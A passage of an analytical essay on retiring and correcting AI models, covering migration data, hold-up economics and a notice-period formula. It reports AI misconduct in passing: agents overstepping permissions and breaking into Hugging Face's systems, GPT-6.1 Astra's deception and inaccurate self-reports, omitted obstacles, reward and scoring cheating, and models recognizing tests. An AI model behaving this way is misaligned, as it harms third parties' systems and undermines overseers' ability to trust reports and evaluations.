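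| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Pooling Kim's figures gives about 86% late for all the Anthropic retirements, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, and about 81% for the four OpenAI retirements with about six months' notice. Doubling or tripling the notice thus seems to have changed little, and the case for longer notice depends heavily on the Assistants API. That closure removed a whole service rather than a model, so developers had to rewrite code instead of changing a name, and Kim accepts that this alone may have made them plan ahead.

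A retirement date that can move may not prompt the same rush to migrate. Google postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1, 2026, and migrations ran at roughly 23 to 29 a week from February to July, with no rush before or after the shutdown. In the week after three of Anthropic's shutdowns, by contrast, fixes ran at 25 times their usual rate. Kim can't tell whether Google shut the model down gradually or whether few of the projects depended on it much.

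Experience didn't seem to make developers migrate on time. Among 85 projects that went through more than one retirement, 73% of migrations were late both the first time and in later retirements, though the later fixes came sooner. Of the commits that named a new model, 8% switched to another provider, and most of the rest stayed with the company that had retired the old one. A provider therefore loses few customers by giving short notice, so it has little commercial reason to give more.

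All of this comes from public code whose authors named the old model in a message. The study misses private company software, which may have more careful owners, and projects that never migrated.

Kim's study also measures the loss of a model, not a change in a model's behavior. When a model closes, its dependants get an error, and some of them write a commit about it. After a correction, requests still succeed, so no error prompts a commit if the product becomes curt or over-cautious. The study's most relevant finding for corrections may be that few developers tested the replacement. Only 4.5% of the matched commits mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, a set of tests that compares new replies with what the product needs, and 8% changed a prompt. Most developers only changed the model name, and many of them would have had no way of knowing that the new model behaved differently.

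### Can software do the migration?

Much of the work of migrating is mechanical. The typical migration in Kim's study changed two files, and for programs that only send prompts it added about six lines. In 94% of cases the developer had written the model's name directly into the source code. Of the matched commits, 43% were labeled as made with help from an AI coding assistant. Kim draws no conclusion from this, and the label doesn't show whether the assistant did well.

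OpenAI now encourages operators to ask Codex, its coding agent, to move a project to the recommended replacement. It also publishes shutdown dates in a form that programs can read, so a team can set up an automatic warning. That would help because, as Kim noticed, the warning email goes to whoever opened the account, who may be a contractor who left long ago.

Coding agents should be good at handling differences between models that cause errors. For example, GPT-5 accepted "minimal" as a reasoning-effort setting, but TecAdmin reports that it isn't listed for GPT-6.1 Terra and that GPT-6.2 Sol rejects "none." The documentation gives the allowed values, and a failed request reveals the problem immediately. Bigger products need more work. Programs built on a fine-tuned model typically added 693 lines, though there were only 62 such programs.

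Differences in behavior are harder, because an agent needs some way to tell whether the new replies are acceptable. Automatic prompt rewriting tries many wordings and keeps the one that scores best on a set of test cases. Kim cites research showing that prompts moved between models without this step can lose a good deal of accuracy. Even with it, the results depend on the tests, as Verint's mixed experience with an automatic tool showed. Operators with no tests get little from the method, and Kim's evidence suggests that most operators have none. OpenAI has made this slightly worse by closing its Evals platform, where some customers kept their tests, on November 30, 2026, eleven days before it shuts down GPT-5.

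Automation can't remove every cost, either. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for input and 2.5 times as much for output. By TecAdmin's prices, the monthly bill for a product that reads a billion tokens (words or word fragments) and writes 200 million would rise from $650 to $2,000. A cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, would cost $200, but the operator would have to check whether it was good enough.

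The choice of test cases also affects whether the flaw returns. The easiest source is the old model's past replies, since every operator who keeps records has thousands of them. If the tool rewrites the prompt until the new model's replies match those records, it will also tend to restore the old model's mistakes. A coaching app whose old model praised every essay would end up with instructions to praise essays in its new prompt, which the operator might never read.

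## When a correction should go ahead although it breaks things

People who rely on a flaw can lose money, time or something more personal when it is removed, but keeping it can hurt other people. Economists have long studied a similar conflict between businesses that come to rely on each other for more than their contracts cover.

### What contracts leave out

A complete contract would set out what each side must do in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain why real contracts are nearly always incomplete. People can't foresee every situation, and writing a term for each one they do foresee may cost more than it is worth. Some terms would be useless because no court could check whether a party had kept them. In the paper's example, a buyer orders 100 pounds of peas for $200. Law and custom fill the gaps in the written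 terms, so neither side expects delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas arrive rotten.

An operator's agreement with a provider has the same kind of gaps. They can agree on a price and a request format, but a promise to keep the model as warm as it is today would be hard to enforce, because no judge could measure warmth.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mainly discuss a different gap, between what designers want from an AI system and the rewards they train it with. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race. The two argue that such mistakes are routine and largely unavoidable, for much the same reasons that contracts are incomplete. Businesses sometimes leave a contract term open on purpose, planning to renegotiate it when they know more, and designers can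 likewise plan to revise the rewards. Many corrections are revisions of this kind. If the argument is right, providers will always need to make them, and each one may also change something that customers took to be part of their agreement with the provider.

### Who can hold up whom

Customers who dislike a change can go elsewhere, but what they have built may be worth less there. Economists call such work a relationship-specific investment. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) uses the example of a printer who installs a press and leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers $4,000 for the press and $1,500 to run it. The next-best customer would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut its payment to just above $3,500 and the printer will still be better off accepting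 than leaving, so $2,000 a day is at risk. With no other customer nearby, the printer could only move the press, which would then be worth $1,000 a day after running costs, so $3,000 a day would be at risk.

Using the other side's sunk investment to get better terms is called hold-up. The printer can do it too, because a newspaper can't quickly find another press. He might claim that the press keeps breaking down and ask for more money, and the publisher would find it hard to disprove this. Klein and colleagues point out that newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers generally don't, perhaps because a book can wait for a press in another city. An operator whose product answers customers live is in the newspaper's position, while one that sorts old documents overnight has more time to look for alternatives.

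An operator's prompts, parsing code and fine-tuned models are relationship-specific investments. If redoing them for an equally good rival would cost $40,000, the provider can impose losses of nearly $40,000 before the operator would gain by switching. In Kim's study of retired models, only 8% of the commits that named a new model moved to another provider, although many of those projects needed so few changes that they may have stayed simply for convenience.

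A correction isn't usually hold-up, because the provider gains nothing when an operator's code stops working. But a provider could present a cost saving as a correction, for example by replacing an expensive model with a cheaper one and describing the old model's long answers as a fault. Operators would find this as hard to disprove as the publisher would find the printer's story about breakdowns. If the provider published examples of the flaw, with measurements from before and after the correction, operators would have evidence they could check.

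When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users got it back within days. They had more power than operators because they all lost the model at once and complained in the same places, and the paying ones could cancel. Operators run into trouble on different days and usually in private. When OpenAI retired the model again in February 2026, few people still chose it each day, by the company's count, and protests failed to bring it back. Users' power seems to have depended on how many of them OpenAI stood to lose.

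That power protects a flaw just as well, as when Microsoft kept other companies' buggy programs working so that customers would still upgrade.

Fear of hold-up also changes what people build. Klein and colleagues expect businesses to make fewer investments specific to one partner and to pay for standby facilities they wouldn't otherwise need. An operator might keep a second set of prompts ready for a rival's model. This makes the next change less disruptive, but the spending doesn't improve the product in the meantime. The economists' other remedy is ownership, which removes the partner who could hold you up. An operator can get something close to it by running a model whose weights are public. No provider can then change the model without the operator's agreement, even to correct it.

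### How much notice should a provider give?

A simple model with invented numbers compares the harm from delaying a correction with the damage from rushing it. Suppose a flaw does H dollars of harm each month the old version stays in service, and withdrawing that version without warning would cost dependants A dollars in failed products and repairs. With D months' notice, that cost falls to A × e^(−D/t), where e is about 2.718 and t measures how slowly dependants adapt. If t is three months, three months' notice cuts the cost to 37% of A, and six months' notice cuts it to 14%.

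The total cost is

H × D + A × e^(−D/t)

A little more notice adds harm at a rate of H a month and reduces breakage at a rate of (A/t) × e^(−D/t) a month. Waiting is worthwhile until the two rates are equal, so the best notice period is

D = t × ln(A / (H × t))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If H × t is greater than A, even the first day of notice costs more than it saves, and the provider should correct the flaw at once.

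Suppose A is $12 million and t is 3 months. If the flaw does $1 million of harm a month, A / (H × t) is 4, and the best notice period is 3 × ln 4, or about 4.2 months. If it instead does $5 million of harm a month, H × t is $15 million, which is more than A, so the correction should go ahead without notice.

| Months of notice | Cost of breakage | Total if harm is $1M a month | Total if harm is $5M a month |
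|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.0M | $12.0M | $12.0M |
| 2 | $6.2M | $8.2M | $16.2M |
| 4.2 | $3.0M | $7.2M | $23.8M |
| 6 | $1.6M | $7.6M | $31.6M |
| 12 | $0.2M | $12.2M | $60.2M |

For the milder flaw, six months' notice costs only about half a million dollars more than the best choice, so a provider needn't worry about a few weeks. Misjudging the harm costs far more. If a provider gives 4.2 months' notice because it believes the flaw does $1 million of harm a month, and the flaw really does $5 million, the loss is almost twice that of an immediate correction.

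In the model, slower adaptation by dependants justifies longer notice only up to a point. With A at $12 million and H at $1 million, the best notice is 2.5 months if t is one month, and it never exceeds about 4.4 months whatever t is. If t is a year or more, the best notice is zero, because the flaw does harm during every month of notice and hardly anyone uses the time to prepare. Kim's data suggest that this is a real danger. The share of late migrations was only about five percentage points lower with six months' notice than with two to four. If breakage fell that slowly, t would be several years. With t at four years and A still at $12 million, the provider should correct at once any flaw that does more than $250,000 of harm a month.

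Late migration isn't the same as breakage, though, and Kim's one case with a year's notice went much better. In the model, breakage also declines smoothly, but many developers act only around a deadline. I trust the model's comparison of H with A/t, the saving from the first month of notice, more than any exact number of months.

A provider can also reduce the harm during the notice period. Suppose a filter on the old snapshot stops four-fifths of the harm from the worse flaw. H falls from $5 million a month to $1 million, and the best notice period rises from zero to 4.2 months. The total cost falls from $12 million to $7.2 million, before adding the cost of the filter and of anything it breaks.

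### When the harm falls on outsiders

Providers and operators may agree on a notice period that is too long, because they don't bear all the harm. Suppose the flaw does $5 million of harm a month, but only $500,000 of that falls on the provider and its operators. The rest falls on people who have no contract with either, such as victims of a fraud the model helped somebody write. If the provider and operators count only their own losses, H is $500,000 and the formula gives a notice period of 6.2 months.

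Delaying the correction costs the provider and operators $4.6 million instead of $12 million, so by their own accounts they have done well. But outsiders lose $4.5 million a month for 6.2 months, or about $28 million, which brings the total to nearly $33 million, compared with $12 million for correcting at once. This can happen without anyone behaving badly. The operators ask for time to repair their products, the provider wants to keep them happy, and the people who would benefit from a faster correction have no part in the discussion.

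Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that a market makes the best use of what people have only if they can trade everything they care about, including the effects of one person's bargain on another. Even then, it gives more weight to people who start with more. In August 2025, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying ChatGPT customers but not for free users, and people who have never opened an account have even less influence.

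A provider can also correct a flaw too soon, because it bears the bad publicity directly while its operators pay for most of the breakage. If the provider bears all of the milder flaw's $1 million a month but only $2 million of the $12 million in breakage, then H × t is $3 million, which is more than its share of the breakage, and it will correct at once. This saves the provider money, but 4.2 months' notice would have been better overall. A safety-first policy can therefore lead a provider to act too soon when the harm is small and others pay for the repairs.

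### Does relying on a behavior create a claim to it?

Feathers thinks anything outside the contract should be "fair game" for the maker to change. On this view, an operator whose code expects short replies has no grounds to complain when they get longer, because nobody promised short replies.

A contract can't cover everything, so its silence about a behavior doesn't settle who should bear the loss when that behavior changes. Much depends on how far the provider encouraged people to rely on the behavior. A provider that advertises its model as a companion has invited attachment, and can't fairly treat that attachment as its users' own mistake. Anthropic tells operators not to parse the wording of its refusal explanations, so an operator that does so anyway has knowingly taken a risk. Most dependence falls between these cases, because the operator never noticed the behavior and the provider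 never mentioned it. The provider is then usually better placed to prevent the loss, since it knows that a change is coming.

People who rely on a behavior have a limited claim on the provider. A correction forces them to adapt, and the provider can make that easier by giving notice, explaining plainly what will change, or helping with repairs. But they aren't entitled to keep the behavior forever, and their claim is weaker still when the flaw itself caused the reliance, as when users grow fond of a model because it flatters them.

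Feathers also points out that compatibility is a choice, and that Steve Jobs once broke it completely to give Apple's systems a fresh start. Feathers would rather avoid the conflict by promising little and preventing clients from relying on anything else. A provider can't easily stop operators from relying on a model's tone, but it could publish a list of behaviors it considers faults and plans to change. An operator who then built on one of them would have much less reason to complain.

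### Is a stable model a safer one?

Operators have their own safety argument for keeping an old version. Suppose a pharmacy chain asks a pinned model 5,000 questions and has pharmacists check every answer. The results apply only to that snapshot. A correction to the model's tone might also change what it tells people about doses, so the chain would have to repeat the whole check.

Testing the new version may not replace what the chain has learned from using the old one. OpenAI can't try a model in every situation it might meet, so it relies on tests that stand in for them, according to its *How we measure alignment*. Models can also recognize a test and behave differently. OpenAI found that models that reason a lot about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that scored better in tests still tended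 to do better in real use. But a chain with two years of records on the old model has evidence about real patients that no test score for the new one can match.

Keeping a stable version also keeps its known faults. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI's product announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. These are the company's own figures, and operators use Sol with the safeguards on. Even so, a business that stays on Sol for stability is keeping a model with a documented tendency to overreach.

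The strength of the argument for stability depends on who can guard against the fault. An operator that knows Sol may overreach can restrict what it has access to, and might reasonably prefer that known fault to a new model it doesn't understand. Restricting access doesn't prevent flattery, however. The operator also has to know about the fault, and a provider that describes it in detail may also inform attackers. The argument for stability is weakest for faults that attackers can use, which is why even software makers devoted to compatibility make exceptions for serious security holes.

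### Dependants who can't adapt

Most breakage looks manageable if we assume that people will adapt. A developer can delete a sentence from a prompt, and a person can get used to a cooler tone. But some who rely on the old behavior can't adapt, like the companies that still ran Windows programs whose authors had left. Chen's post for Microsoft adds that game makers had added fixes to later copies without keeping track, and no longer knew how many versions were in circulation or which ones had a given problem. A small charity with a chatbot that a volunteer built two years ago is probably in the same position. Someone who is attached to a particular model can't adapt by editing anything.

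In the notice model, dependants who will never prepare, however long they have, are a reason for a shorter notice period. Suppose they account for $3 million of the $12 million in breakage. Notice can then reduce only the other $9 million. With harm at $1 million a month, the best period falls from 4.2 months to 3 × ln 3, or about 3.3 months, because extra time does nothing for the people who most need help.

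More time won't help them, but the provider could find the accounts that still call the old version and contact a person at each, or offer to convert the prompts itself. It could also keep the old version running for a short list of customers who can't move, as Microsoft does with shims for particular programs. This is acceptable when the flaw harms only those customers and they know about it, but not when it harms the charity's clients, who didn't choose the chatbot and can't tell which version they are talking to.

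### Correcting a model before anyone depends on it

The cheapest time to correct a model is before its release, when no customer's product relies on it and A is zero. A may stay small for a while afterward. Suppose it grows by $1 million for each month the model is on sale, and that H is $1 million a month and t is three months, as before. During the first three months, A is no more than H × t, so the provider should correct the flaw at once. After a year, A has reached $12 million, and the provider should give 4.2 months' notice before correcting the same flaw. OpenAI's quick rollback of the flattering GPT-4o fits this pattern.

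Waiting also does harm, because people go without whatever the new model does better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the choice between releasing a system now and delaying until the designers know more about what to reward depends on how large the risks of early release are. Suppose a repair takes two months and the model would bring its users $3 million of benefit a month. Delay then costs $6 million. If the provider releases the model and corrects it two months later, a flaw that does $1 million of harm a month costs $2 million, and the correction causes another $2 million of breakage. The total is $4 million, so releasing is the better choice. If the flaw does $5 million of harm a month, releasing costs $12 million and the provider should wait.

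OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in late September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behavior than in the model's predecessor. In some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

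The model had also improved in that it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness," or giving up before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope and still have it push through obstacles. It sounds as if correcting one behavior disturbed another, since a model that gives up less easily may also be less willing to stop when it should. But OpenAI hadn't established the cause and said it would investigate.

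Shelving the model was probably right. Much of the harm would have fallen on people who never dealt with OpenAI, because an agent that exceeds its permissions can damage their systems too, as Hugging Face had found in July. And nobody had yet built a product around the model's persistence. If OpenAI had released the model and made it more cautious six months later, operators' agents would have begun pausing to ask permission in the middle of jobs they used to finish.

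The delay was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, nearly two months after OpenAI scrapped its predecessor, GPT-6.1. The repair seems to have been partial. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Problems with honest reporting were one of the two reasons OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1. The report compares the new models with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on what customers would otherwise have got.

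An outside test was more favorable. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating on a task's scoring instead of doing the task, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Cheating on scoring is a different fault from leaving obstacles out of a report, so the two findings don't conflict.

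OpenAI also corrected the GPT-6.2 models' refusals before release, after noticing that the models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests. The same change after release could have cut off security engineers and biologists in the middle of their work. But a provider can avoid this disruption only if its tests reveal the fault before release. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. Good test scores before release are therefore becoming weaker evidence of how a model will behave once people build on it.
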